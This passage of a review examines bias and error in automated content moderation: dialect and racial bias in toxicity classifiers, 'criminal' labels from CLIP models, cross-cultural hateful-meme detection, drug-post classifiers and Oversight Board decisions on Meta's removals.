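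Hiring more Black annotators might not be enough to fix the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race made no difference to how they rated AAE posts, but their beliefs did. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Expertise did not prevent the problem either. Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The Chicago experts saw more aggression in young people's tweets than outsiders did, although the experts were labelling for a different purpose.

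Another explanation is that classifiers react to particular words. Davidson and colleagues checked this with two words. A spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black Americans use casually, appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A common sexist insult appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. When they compared only tweets containing one of these words, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, one classifier labeled 58% of the AAE tweets with the n-word variant hateful, compared with 64% of the white-aligned ones.

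But the two words account for only about a quarter of the original gap. That classifier labeled 22.2% of all AAE tweets hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. It flagged almost every tweet containing either word. Such tweets made up about 4% of the AAE set and 0.65% of the white-aligned set, so they contributed just over three points. The rest of the gap could come from other swear words, harmless features of AAE, or real differences in what people were tweeting about.

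Identity words are a clearer case of the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences containing the neutral group names from their word-swapping test and found that annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data could lower its error rate by treating group names as evidence of hate speech.

Ghimire suggests instead that AAE is rare in training data, so models associate its unfamiliar features with abuse. This may be true of toxic-bert, but Ghimire did not test the explanation, and it does not fit the dataset behind the widest gaps that Davidson and colleagues found. AAE was over-represented in that dataset because its creators searched Twitter for words from a hate speech dictionary, some of which are common in AAE. Adding more AAE tweets collected and labelled in the same way would probably strengthen the association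 between AAE and offence.

### How much the dialect scores can show

The audits by Sap, Davidson and Ghimire all used Blodgett's model to identify AAE, as did the experiments in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had used a different method. Davidson and colleagues warn that the model may identify AAE partly by words that annotators treated as signs of abuse, which would exaggerate the gap.

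Dialect is also an imperfect stand-in for race. Many African Americans do not write in AAE or do so only sometimes, and some other people use it too. In the survey data that Sap and colleagues used, the correlation between a tweet's AAE score and its author being African American was only 0.21. Even so, the classifiers flagged African American authors' tweets more often when the researchers compared authors by self-reported race instead of dialect. This is good evidence that the dialect model alone does not explain the gap, although the sample included only 374 African Americans.

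The 80% cut-off also limits the AAE sample to tweets with the most distinctive language, so someone who writes mostly standard English with an occasional AAE phrase might face a smaller penalty than the audits suggest. Someone whose slang is absent from the model's training data could be misread just as badly but would be missing from the sample. Word embeddings trained on AAE tweets from elsewhere were of little use for classifying the tweets of gang-involved youth in Chicago.

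*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, recommends using dialect labels from people where possible. It also warns that detecting dialect can amount to detecting race. A platform that scored its users' dialect to treat them fairly would also have a tool for sorting them by likely race, which it could later use for other purposes.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

Changing the labelling task takes little effort, and in the experiment by Sap and colleagues it cut the share of AAE tweets that workers labelled offensive to anyone by 9 to 12 percentage points. A classifier trained on the new labels could improve by more or less than that.

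Other researchers change the training and keep the labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained one part of a system to detect abuse and another to predict, from the same internal features, whether a tweet contains signs of AAE. They also trained the first part to make the second fail, so that it would learn to detect abuse without relying on dialect. They report that this adversarial training substantially reduced the false positive rate for AAE with only a minimal effect on hate speech detection overall. A platform should still check recall on AAE tweets separately, since a classifier can reduce false positives by flagging fewer posts of every kind, including threats against Black users.

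Finer categories may help a little. The dataset with the widest gaps separated hate speech from merely offensive language. In the n-word test, the classifier trained on it labeled 42% of the AAE tweets as merely offensive, compared with 35% of the white-aligned ones. A platform that deleted only hate speech would therefore remove fewer AAE tweets than one that deleted both categories. But the classifier still labeled most of the AAE tweets in that test as hate speech.

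Dorn and colleagues told language models whether a writer belonged to the group a slur refers to, which is information people use to interpret the slur. In one version, they also asked the models to reason step by step. This brought only limited improvement. Even if it had worked well, a platform would need to know its users' gender identity or sexuality, which many people have good reason not to disclose. Anyone could also claim to belong to a group to get a slur past the filter.

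Most of these results come from models that engineers would no longer choose in late 2026. The newest language models may classify posts written in AAE or containing reclaimed slurs much more accurately. Platforms could test this fairly easily by repeating the 2019 comparisons with current models, and publish the false positive rates.

### Faces labelled "criminal"

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) studied 14 publicly available CLIP-type models, some trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and others on about two billion. They gave each model 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits had agreed to take part, stated their own race and gender, and posed with neutral expressions in the same grey T-shirt.

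Each model matched every portrait to one of eight descriptions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the other seven were of an animal, three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person. The table shows the share of men whose portraits the models matched to "criminal". "Large" is the biggest model design in the study (ViT-L-14), and "small" is one of the smaller ones (ViT-B-32).

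| Men shown | Large, 400 million pairs | Large, 2 billion pairs | Small, 400 million pairs | Small, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 77% | 99% | 80% |
| Latino | 2% | 71% | 98% | 51% |
| White | 8% | 61% | 89% | 33% |
| Asian | 0% | 29% | 89% | 10% |

With more training data, the large model's "criminal" rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men, 69 for Latino men and 53 for white men. Most of this increase came from a switch from one insulting label to another, as the "suspicious person" rate fell by 65 points for Black men, 75 for Latino men and 52 for white men. For Black men, the combined rate of the two labels hardly changed.

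Looking at one group is not enough. In the small model, more data reduced the "criminal" rate for every group of men, but the rate fell much further for white men than for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46. In the large model, that gap grew from 4 points to 16.

Birhane and colleagues warn that using different labels, or even replacing "human being" with a synonym, could easily reverse the results. The forced choice makes the numbers look more dramatic, because most of the options were insults and a portrait contains no evidence for any of them. The cause of the changes is also unclear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites earlier work that found more hateful content in the larger training set. That could help explain the large model's behaviour, but the small model was trained on the same data and its "criminal" rate fell.

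The finding matters for moderation because many classifiers rely on CLIP's embeddings, even though no moderation system needs to decide whether a face looks criminal. Birhane and colleagues found that portraits of people of the same race and gender had visibly similar embeddings. If annotators were quicker to see a threat in photographs of young Black men, a classifier trained on their labels could use that similarity to learn the same bias. Whether this happens depends on the training data, and the face test did not measure it.

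*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artworks and found that their performance varied with gender and artistic style. Even after fine-tuning, the classifiers had trouble telling artistic nudity from pornography by the image alone. The paper proposes a method that also uses text.

Few published audits compare a VLM moderator's errors by the race or gender of the people shown. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, judging whether street scenes look safe. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), researchers gave VLMs images from 56 cities and added a race or ethnicity to the prompt. Describing the persona as Black or African American raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts on the same images by about 22 percentage points in both LLaVA and Qwen, while a white persona made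 little difference. A mention of race in a caption might affect moderation verdicts similarly, but this needs its own test because a caption is different from a persona in the instructions.

### Classifiers that use both image and text

*Decoding Digital Discourse Through Multimodal Text and Image Machine Learning Models* (Nguyen, 2025) is closer to the subject of these audits than most work on joint image-and-text classifiers. The study collected posts about race and LGBTQ+ people from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, all with text inside the image. Annotators labelled 13,000 of them, and the researchers used 8,521 to train and test classifiers for hate, opposition to hate, and positive or negative sentiment.

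At first, adding the images did not help detect hate. BERT, a text-only model, and the best multimodal model both classified 91% of the posts correctly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.64 respectively. A model based on CLIP had a macro-F1 of 0.59. The published figures imply that only about a tenth of the test posts were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 90% of the time. They also imply that BERT found roughly a fifth of the hateful posts.

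Nguyen's team then added artificial examples of the rarer classes and information about each post's topic, and the best multimodal macro-F1 for hate rose to 0.79. That improvement is hard to interpret because BERT did not get the same additions. The new scores also imply that about 28% of one model's test posts were hateful, compared with about 5% of another's, which should not happen if both used the same test set.

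The study does not report error rates by group, although its annotators recorded which race, gender identity or sexual orientation each post referred to. The researchers could have used these labels to compare error rates, and they recommend doing so in future work. The comparison would show which groups the classifiers protect least. To learn whose harmless posts the classifiers flag, researchers would also need to know the posters' dialect or identity. Very few studies of joint image-text classifiers measure either gap, so most of what is known about bias by dialect and race comes from models that process only text or only images.

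Testing captions and photographs separately can miss false positives that depend on both. Suppose a classifier flags posts that score 0.60 or more, and gives 0.40 to a harmless photograph of a white man with a caption in standard English. Writing the caption in African American English adds 0.15, and replacing the man with a Black man in the same pose adds 0.10. Either change alone leaves the post below the threshold, at 0.55 or 0.50, but both together raise the score to 0.65, and the platform flags the post. An audit that varied only the caption or only the photograph would find no false positives, so auditors need to test all four combinations.

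## Hateful memes from several language communities

The annotators for Hateful Memes judged English memes from American groups. To test classifiers elsewhere, some researchers have asked people in several countries to label the same memes, which isolates differences in judgement. Others have used memes that each community made itself, which also tests whether a classifier can handle local slang, jokes and politics.

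### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) took 300 memes, mostly in English, from one website and translated their text into German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. People in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the version in their own language. On average, the labels from two countries matched for 74% of the memes. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%. The labels from all five countries matched for 44% of the memes.

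Part of this disagreement is ordinary variation between people. When the researchers ignored country and compared random groups of five annotations, the groups disagreed on 21% of the memes, versus 26% for the average pair of countries. The 33% disagreement between the United States and India was far outside the range for random groups.

Agreement between countries also varied by topic. It was 78% for memes about religion but only 61% for memes about LGBTQ+ people. American and Chinese annotators gave the same label to just 42% of the memes about LGBTQ+ people, below the 50% expected if both had labelled by coin toss.

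Seven people with ties to both India and the United States explained why the two countries differed on certain memes. About 54% of their reasons concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Language errors made up 5%, so poor translation was not the main cause of the differences.

An earlier project had found a similar gap between American and German labels. For *GerMemeHate*, Gold, Aggarwal and Zesch (2021) translated 230 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset into German and had two German speakers label them under the original definition. The German speakers labelled 38% hateful, compared with 52% under the original labels. They did not know some of the American stereotypes, such as the claim that Black people can't swim. They labelled only nine memes hateful that the original labels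 did not, and four of those were about the Second World War, on which German law is strict.

Bui and colleagues then asked five large vision-language models whether each meme was hateful, testing every model in all five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. Of the 50 resulting combinations, the models' answers matched the American labels best in 42 and the Indian labels worst in 30. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers matched two sets of labels when it saw only the image.

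| Language of the memes | Match with labels from that language's country | Match with American labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| German | 71.6% | 73.8% |
| Spanish | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Hindi | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 71.3% |

Even on memes in Hindi, GPT-4o agreed more often with Americans, who had seen the English version, than with Indians, who had seen the Hindi one. Some of the gap could come from the labels. If the annotators in one country disagreed more with each other, their combined labels would be harder for any model to match.

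Bui and colleagues tried two simple remedies on GPT-4o and the best open model, Qwen2-VL. Writing the instructions in the local language did not significantly change how well the models matched local labels. Naming the country in the prompt usually made the match slightly worse. Demographic details had also hardly helped models predict people's labels in the competition on annotator disagreement.

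The memes were originally in English, so this test cannot show how a model would handle a joke that someone in Delhi made for other people in Delhi.

### Memes from six languages

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and kept each dataset's own labels. The Arabic set contains a lot of political propaganda and religious symbolism, and the Spanish memes are Mexican. The paper calls the German set GerMemeHate and cites *Multi3Hate* as its source. Both collections consist of translated English memes, so the German set is not native, although the paper describes all six sets that way.

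Seven general vision-language models classified the memes under four conditions. The instructions were in English or in the meme's language, with either no examples or one example per label. Two native speakers of each language chose examples they considered typical of local memes. The table gives macro-F1 for two of the models. "Local" means instructions in the meme's language.

| Memes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | Gemini 2.5 Flash, local | Gemini 2.5 Flash, local with examples | GPT-4o mini, English | GPT-4o mini, local | GPT-4o mini, local with examples |
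|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Bengali | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| German | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

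The datasets define hate differently, and the share of hateful memes ranges from 13% in Arabic to 58% in German, so Gemini's scores don't show that it understands Arabic memes better than English ones. A program that flagged nothing would score about 0.47 on the Arabic set and 0.33 on the Italian one.

The study's appendix separates the two kinds of error. These are the rates without examples.

| Memes | Gemini, English: harmless flagged | Gemini, English: hateful missed | GPT-4o mini, English: harmless flagged | GPT-4o mini, English: hateful missed | GPT-4o mini, local: harmless flagged | GPT-4o mini, local: hateful missed |
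|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4% | 50% | 22% | 14% | 57% | 7% |
| Bengali | 6% | 70% | 18% | 50% | 17% | 60% |
| English | 22% | 52% | 45% | 30% | 29% | 36% |
| German | 63% | 9% | 75% | 18% | 88% | 27% |
| Italian | 6% | 54% | 25% | 35% | 6% | 38% |
| Spanish | 12% | 30% | 17% | 45% | 11% | 54% |

Gemini seldom flagged harmless memes in Arabic, Bengali or Italian, but it missed at least half of the hateful ones. In German it often flagged harmless memes but caught most of the hateful ones. The German figures are consistent with a test of only 19 memes, 8 harmless and 11 hateful, in which case a single harmless meme would change the false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points.

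In the English row, the local instructions and the English instructions are the same, so GPT-4o mini's error rates should match. Its macro-F1 does match, but its false positive rate is 45% in one column and 29% in the other. The rates may come from separate runs, or some may be wrong. Either way, a difference of 10 or 15 points elsewhere in the table may not be real.

GPT-4o mini's jump in error rate from 22% to 57% on harmless Arabic memes is harder to dismiss, although the figures are not fully consistent. At the dataset's share of hateful memes, those error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.46, not 0.32.

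### What a translated caption loses

A platform with a good English classifier and few Arabic speakers might translate Arabic captions into English and classify the result. Wang and colleagues tested this approach by running captions through Google Translate. Every model did better with the original captions than with the translations.

One Arabic meme shows how translation can turn a harmless caption into a false positive. It pictures someone reacting with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint during an argument. The complaint literally translates as "You made me hate girls", but in colloquial Arabic it is closer to "You've put me off dating", because the verb is weaker than the English "hate". The literal translation loses the tone that made the original harmless and puts "hate" next to a word for a group defined by gender, a pattern that models learn to treat as hate speech.

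Translation can also hide hate. According to Wang and colleagues, it often turned sarcastic Bengali captions into bland statements and replaced Arabic dialect and local political references with neutral phrases. Suppose people in one region call Ruritanians "lamps" as an insult. A correct translation of "Time to switch off the lamps" would look like advice on saving electricity. Gold and colleagues describe an English meme that used the word "camp" to allude to the Holocaust. To keep the allusion in German, a translator must use "Lager" rather than the borrowed word "Camp".

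Poor translation may not explain the whole drop, though. Native speakers rated samples of the translated captions from 1 to 4 for how well they kept the meaning. Spanish captions translated into English averaged only 2.89, but scores also fell for Arabic and German, whose translated captions averaged 3.75 and 4.

The test's design may also have caused some of the drop. The researchers translated the caption they gave the model as text but not the words in the image, so a model could receive an English caption alongside a picture with the same sentence in Arabic. A platform could avoid this mismatch by giving the model both versions of the caption and explaining which was which. The study did not test this.

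### Local instructions and local examples

Wang and colleagues conclude that instructions in the local language and local examples both improve detection significantly, but their results support this more strongly for examples. Without examples, switching from English to local-language instructions lowered the average macro-F1 of five of the seven models. The Chinese version of CogVLM2 fell from 0.48 to 0.29. Only Gemini and the older, much weaker InstructBLIP improved.

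The researchers suggest that local instructions made GPT-4o mini react too strongly to slang and aggressive words. This explanation fits its results in Arabic. But in Bengali, Italian and Spanish, it flagged no more harmless memes with local instructions than with English ones, and it missed more hateful memes.

Some of the losses don't show in the averages. With local instructions, Gemini's mean score rose slightly, but its score on Italian memes fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues class Qwen2.5-VL as robust to the language of the instructions, and its mean fell by only 0.03. But its score on Spanish memes dropped from 0.49 to 0.34, and the share of harmless Bengali memes it flagged rose from 20% to 64%. A platform that chose its instructions by the average score could make moderation much worse for Bengali speakers without noticing.

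Examples helped the weakest models most. With local instructions, two examples raised InstructBLIP's mean from 0.39 to 0.59 and Gemini's from 0.67 to 0.68.

InstructBLIP probably didn't learn much about local culture from two memes. With English instructions and no examples, it scored 0.10 on the Arabic set, about what a program would get by flagging every meme. The examples may have taught it only to use both labels. Wang and colleagues did not try examples from another culture, so their results cannot show how much using local examples matters. They also used one fixed set of examples per language and acknowledge that other sets might have worked differently.

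For the stronger models, examples often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. With local instructions, examples cut GPT-4o mini's false positive rate on Arabic memes from 57% to 10%, but the share of hateful memes it missed rose from 7% to 36%. With examples, Gemini missed fewer hateful Bengali memes (50%, down from 68%) but flagged more harmless ones (22%, up from 9%). The clearest improvement was Gemini's on Arabic memes, where the share of hateful memes it missed fell from 54% to 33% and its false positive rate rose only from 2% to 4%.

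The study also covered two systems built for hateful memes. One of them, PromptHate, did well on languages related to the one it had trained on, such as Italian after training on Spanish memes, but its scores fell sharply on more distant languages. Wang and colleagues recommend combining small models trained on local memes with a large general one.

### Newer models on Arabic memes

Developers have since replaced all the general models in these two studies. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter, 37% of them hateful. Three native speakers labelled the memes using a definition close to that of Hateful Memes, so a meme that is merely rude counts as harmless. They agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.91).

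The table shows results on the 1,000 test memes. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | How it was adapted | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Instructions only | 10% | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Instructions only | 28% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instructions only | 32% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Instructions only | 46% | 6% | 0.71 |
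| Qwen3-VL-8B | Five similar examples | 45% | 7% | 0.71 |
| MARBERTv2 (text only) | Fine-tuned | 60% | 18% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fine-tuned | 66% | 13% | 0.77 |

With instructions alone, every model missed more than half of the hateful memes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only one in ten. In the Bluesky tests, a Gemini 3.5 model found 67% of the harmful posts in a random sample, although those tests used different rules and covered other kinds of harm. MARBERTv2, a small Arabic model given only the memes' text, had the same macro-F1 as Gemini 2.5 Pro after fine-tuning.

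After fine-tuning on 3,500 Arabic memes, Qwen3-VL-8B found twice as many hateful memes as before, but it also flagged three times as many harmless ones. If 2% of memes were hateful and these error rates held, about one in eleven of the fine-tuned model's flags would be correct, compared with nearly one in five for GPT-5.

Hateful memes on real platforms may be harder to detect than those in the test. Before the annotators started, the researchers used another model, Gemma 3, to select likely hateful memes from a pool of 71,000, so hate that Gemma missed was probably less likely to enter the dataset.

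In a few-shot test, Kmainasi and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B labelled Arabic memes that were similar in picture and text to the one it had to classify. A single similar example lowered macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.57, perhaps because one example can show only one of the two labels. Five similar examples raised it to 0.71, while five random Arabic memes left it almost unchanged at 0.65. Matching the language was therefore not enough, and examples helped most when they resembled the meme being classified.

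Asking the models to explain their reasoning in Arabic before answering made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.73, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell slightly. The explanations showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed hateful memes because it treated implied attacks on women or religious groups as humour or satire, though it generally read the dialect correctly and recognised the picture. Many of its false positives were crude jokes in dialect that the annotators had judged offensive but not hateful.

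*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* tested four models on memes from 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Gemini 3 showed the same pattern here. The memes it flagged were usually hateful, but it missed many of the hateful memes from X and Weibo. Giving the models the text of the original post improved results on all three platforms, mainly because they found more of the hateful memes.

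If a model can interpret a meme but misclassifies it, changing the questions it is given may help. Bueno, Hirlimann and Kasneci (2026), in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026*, had a version of Qwen3-VL answer a series of narrow questions with fixed options about each meme, then used the answers as features for detecting hate. This worked better than asking the model directly whether a meme was homophobic or transphobic, with substantial gains on Chinese and Hindi memes. In a competition, the system ranked first in English, second in Chinese and third in Hindi.

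Models fail on other memes because they lack background knowledge. In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and Kabir (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to explain 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English. Adding a short note on the cultural context raised the explanations' average score, as rated by another language model, from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. The notes helped least with errors involving wordplay and the sound of words. The study tested understanding rather than hate detection, and on a platform, someone who knew the culture would have to write the note first.

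## Drug posts on Instagram: dealers, patients and health advice

Classifiers often fail on memes because they fail to detect the humor, but with drug posts the difficulty is often in telling why someone posted a picture, even when its contents are easy to identify. Dealers, patients and people in recovery may all photograph the same pills, and only some of them are breaking a rule.

### A system that looks for dealers

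Hu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Illicit Drug Dealers on Instagram with Large-scale Multimodal Data Fusion*, tried to identify dealers from their accounts as well as their posts. Their program searched Instagram for 200 drug-related hashtags supplied by experts and kept posts whose pictures an image classifier recognised as drugs. It then searched for new hashtags found in those posts. It also saved the profiles of people who had commented, since dealers also advertise in comments. Ten people spent about 400 hours labelling the results, which gave 1,406 dealer accounts and 2,485 others. Some accounts appear more than once, so the dataset has 2,815 examples of dealers and 3,206 of other users.

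Each example has up to four parts: the picture in the post, the caption or comment, the account's bio, and the latest ten pictures on its profile. A text encoder turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and an image encoder turns each picture into a list of 2,048. The early-fusion version averages the lists for the profile pictures, joins the resulting four lists into a single list of 5,632 numbers, and uses it to estimate the probability that the account belongs to a dealer. The late-fusion version averages the scores of four separate classifiers.

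| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture in the post | 69.7% | 62.6% | 68.5% |
| Profile pictures | 84.0% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Caption or comment | 87.2% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| Bio | 84.4% | 76.5% | 93.1% |
| Picture in the post and caption or comment | 95.0% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| All four, late fusion | 94.5% | 96.9% | 90.3% |
| All four, early fusion | 95.6% | 96.4% | 93.4% |

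The picture in the post was the weakest evidence, as Hu and colleagues had expected, because dealers and ordinary users post similar pictures. Combining it with the caption or comment gave much better results than using either alone. This combination helped far more here than it did in detecting aggression or substance use in the Chicago tweets. Adding the profile raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

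The results for the bio look too good. About 56% of the dealer examples had no bio, compared with 17% of the others, yet a classifier that used only the bio found 93% of the dealers. The published figures suggest that the test included the examples without a bio. If it did, the classifier must have learned to treat a missing bio as a sign of dealing. The fused system replaces missing parts with zeros, so it could learn the same shortcut, which would count against anyone who hasn't filled in their profile.

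The split between training and test data may also have helped the classifier. Hu and colleagues trained it on 70% of the dataset and tested it on the other 30%, but unlike the Chicago team, they do not report keeping all of an account's examples in the same set. Some of the test accounts may therefore also have been in the training data.

### One dealer among a thousand accounts

The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that dealers made up about 44% of the test examples. The formula from the first section then gives the false positive rate of the best system:

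FPR = (0.44 / 0.56) × (0.036 / 0.964) × 0.934 ≈ 0.027

Suppose one Instagram account in 1,000 belongs to a dealer and the platform runs the classifier on 100,000 accounts. The classifier would find about 93 of the 100 dealers but also flag about 2,700 other people. Only about 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 96% in the test.

Hu and colleagues added more non-dealers, up to eight for every dealer, and report that the results hardly changed. But at that ratio one account in nine still belongs to a dealer, and they acknowledge that the real share is probably far smaller. The 2.7% false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because most people never post about drugs, while the non-dealers in the original test came from searches for drug hashtags. The figure is a more realistic guide for people who post about drugs without selling them. But it is an average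 over all the non-dealers in the test, so the rate for patients or people in recovery could be much higher.

Legal businesses are another likely source of errors. Hu and colleagues report that dealers' text often contains contact details, delivery areas and payment methods, and that legal and illegal trade share such features. A licensed cannabis shop would post much of the same information. Whether flagging the shop is a mistake depends on the purpose, because the police would care about its licence, while Instagram's guidelines in mid-2021 banned sales of illegal or prescription drugs "even if legal in your region".

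### Newer systems

Later researchers have added language models and information about users' connections. *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection* (2025) describes a system for Twitter that links users, posts and keywords in a network and combines the network with a language model. It does not use pictures. The system is meant to work even when traffickers are rare and labelled examples are scarce, two problems that the balanced Instagram test avoids. Follows and replies could help distinguish a dealer from someone making a joke, but they could also lead the system to flag a person in recovery who still follows old friends.

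Language models can also use context to tell whether an ambiguous slang term refers to an opioid, according to *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026). That would remove some false positives, but a post can clearly be about opioids without offering to sell them.

Vision-language models can use both pictures and words, but the best figures for them come from a test of whether drugs appear in a video. Levi and colleagues asked each model questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and counted the video as positive if any answer was yes. Under this rule, a recovery video that featured drugs would be a correct positive, since some advertisers would avoid it too. All six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, apparently because of the word "addiction", and they generally did worse on videos in languages other than English.

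The professional reviewers in that test had precision and recall of 0.98, which implies a false positive rate of about 2%. If 1% of videos featured drugs, alcohol or tobacco, even the reviewers' flags would be correct only about a third of the time. A platform could ask a VLM whether the person in a post is offering to sell drugs, which is closer to the purpose of most drug rules. Levi and colleagues did not test how well the models answer that question.

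### The same pills under different captions

Suppose someone posts a photograph of white tablets on a kitchen table. The caption "Ten left, message me" would make it look like an offer to sell. "Ninety days without these" would make it a recovery story, "Do these give anyone else headaches?" would make it a request for medical advice, and "Packed for a week with the in-laws" would make it a joke. A category that covers any mention or picture of a drug, like the one for the Chicago tweets, would include all four posts. But the Chicago experts apparently didn't consider a visible joint enough to label a tweet as substance use.

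Recovery and satirical videos can greatly outnumber videos of substance use. In *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction*, Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected TikTok videos under 585 hashtags related to drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and examined 351 of them closely. About 34% promoted recovery, 28% were satirical and 13% were educational. Only 26% showed a substance, and 6.5% showed someone using one.

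Sales may be more common on TikTok than these shares suggest. The researchers could collect only public videos that the platform's algorithm had surfaced, so they missed anything moderators had already deleted. Sellers may also use other hashtags. Hashtags about recovery and harm reduction (making drug use less dangerous for people who have not stopped) linked many of the other groups of hashtags, so a filter that treated drug hashtags as suspicious would catch many people who were trying to help.

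People also find these videos hard to classify. In a trial on 40 videos, two coders agreed with a kappa of only 0.51 on the topic and 0.58 on whether the video showed a substance. The researchers settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, which a platform cannot do for millions of posts.

### A patient who asked about Adderall

Several disputes over drug posts have reached the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Its decisions describe what software and reviewers did at each step. In the first case, reviewers misjudged a post that the software judged correctly.

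The Oversight Board's *Asking for Adderall®* concerns a post from June 2021 in a private Facebook group for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The user had taken Adderall before, found that it worked, and wanted to know how to raise it with a doctor without seeming to be after drugs. Meta's classifier gave the post a low score, nobody reported it, and it stayed up for almost two months. Meta then included it in a random sample of posts for training the classifier. A reviewer labelled it a violation, and Meta deletes any post that gets that label, even when the review is only meant to collect training data.

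The rule when the user wrote the post banned attempts to buy, sell, trade, donate, gift or solicit pharmaceutical drugs. By the time the Oversight Board ruled, it also explicitly allowed people to discuss whether a drug was affordable, accessible or effective in a medical context. The user had asked for advice, not drugs, so the post broke neither version. A second reviewer nevertheless rejected the user's appeal. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Board took the case, and restored the post in September 2021.

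By then the user had served a full 30-day restriction, which Meta had imposed because the removal added a strike to earlier ones on the account. During that time the user could not post or take part in groups, including the one where they had gone for advice. Meta handled appeals in the order they arrived and gave no priority to people whose accounts it had restricted.

The mistake could also have led to others. If the wrong label had stayed in the training data, the classifier would have learned from it that a patient's question was a violation. Meta corrected the label when it restored the post, but it presumably never finds most such errors, because very few posts reach the Oversight Board.

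Meta had some reason to be cautious. It told the Oversight Board that reviewers cannot assess a user's intent, and that some people in medical groups may be dealing or struggling with addiction. Its internal definitions also treat Adderall and Xanax as pharmaceutical drugs when people take them as intended, but as "non-medical drugs" when people take them to get high. Stricter rules apply to non-medical drugs. Users could not know this, because Meta had not published the definitions.

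### Ayahuasca and a ban on praise

The Oversight Board's *Ayahuasca brew* case concerns an Instagram post by a spiritual school in Brazil. The picture showed a dark brown liquid in a jar and two bottles, and the text called ayahuasca a remedy for those with the courage to face themselves. Ayahuasca is a psychoactive drink that some Indigenous and religious groups use in ceremonies, and Brazil permits its religious use.

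Software flagged the post for review in July 2021 because it had about 4,000 views and was spreading quickly. Meta said neither the image nor the text had triggered the review. A human reviewer removed the post, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta told the school that it had removed the post "for sale of illegal or regulated goods", although the school had offered nothing for sale.

At the time, Instagram's published guidelines covered only buying and selling drugs. Meta also applied Facebook's rules to Instagram, and these banned speaking positively about non-medical drugs. The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post broke Facebook's rule but ordered the company to restore it. The board found no close link between the post and any harm, since the post was mainly religious and did not explain how to obtain or use ayahuasca. Meta had argued that the drink's hallucinogenic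 ingredient is dangerous and that European courts had accepted bans on using it.

The reviewers had applied Facebook's rule correctly when they removed the school's post, and an accurate classifier would have removed it sooner. The Oversight Board therefore recommended changing the rule to allow positive discussion of traditional and religious uses.

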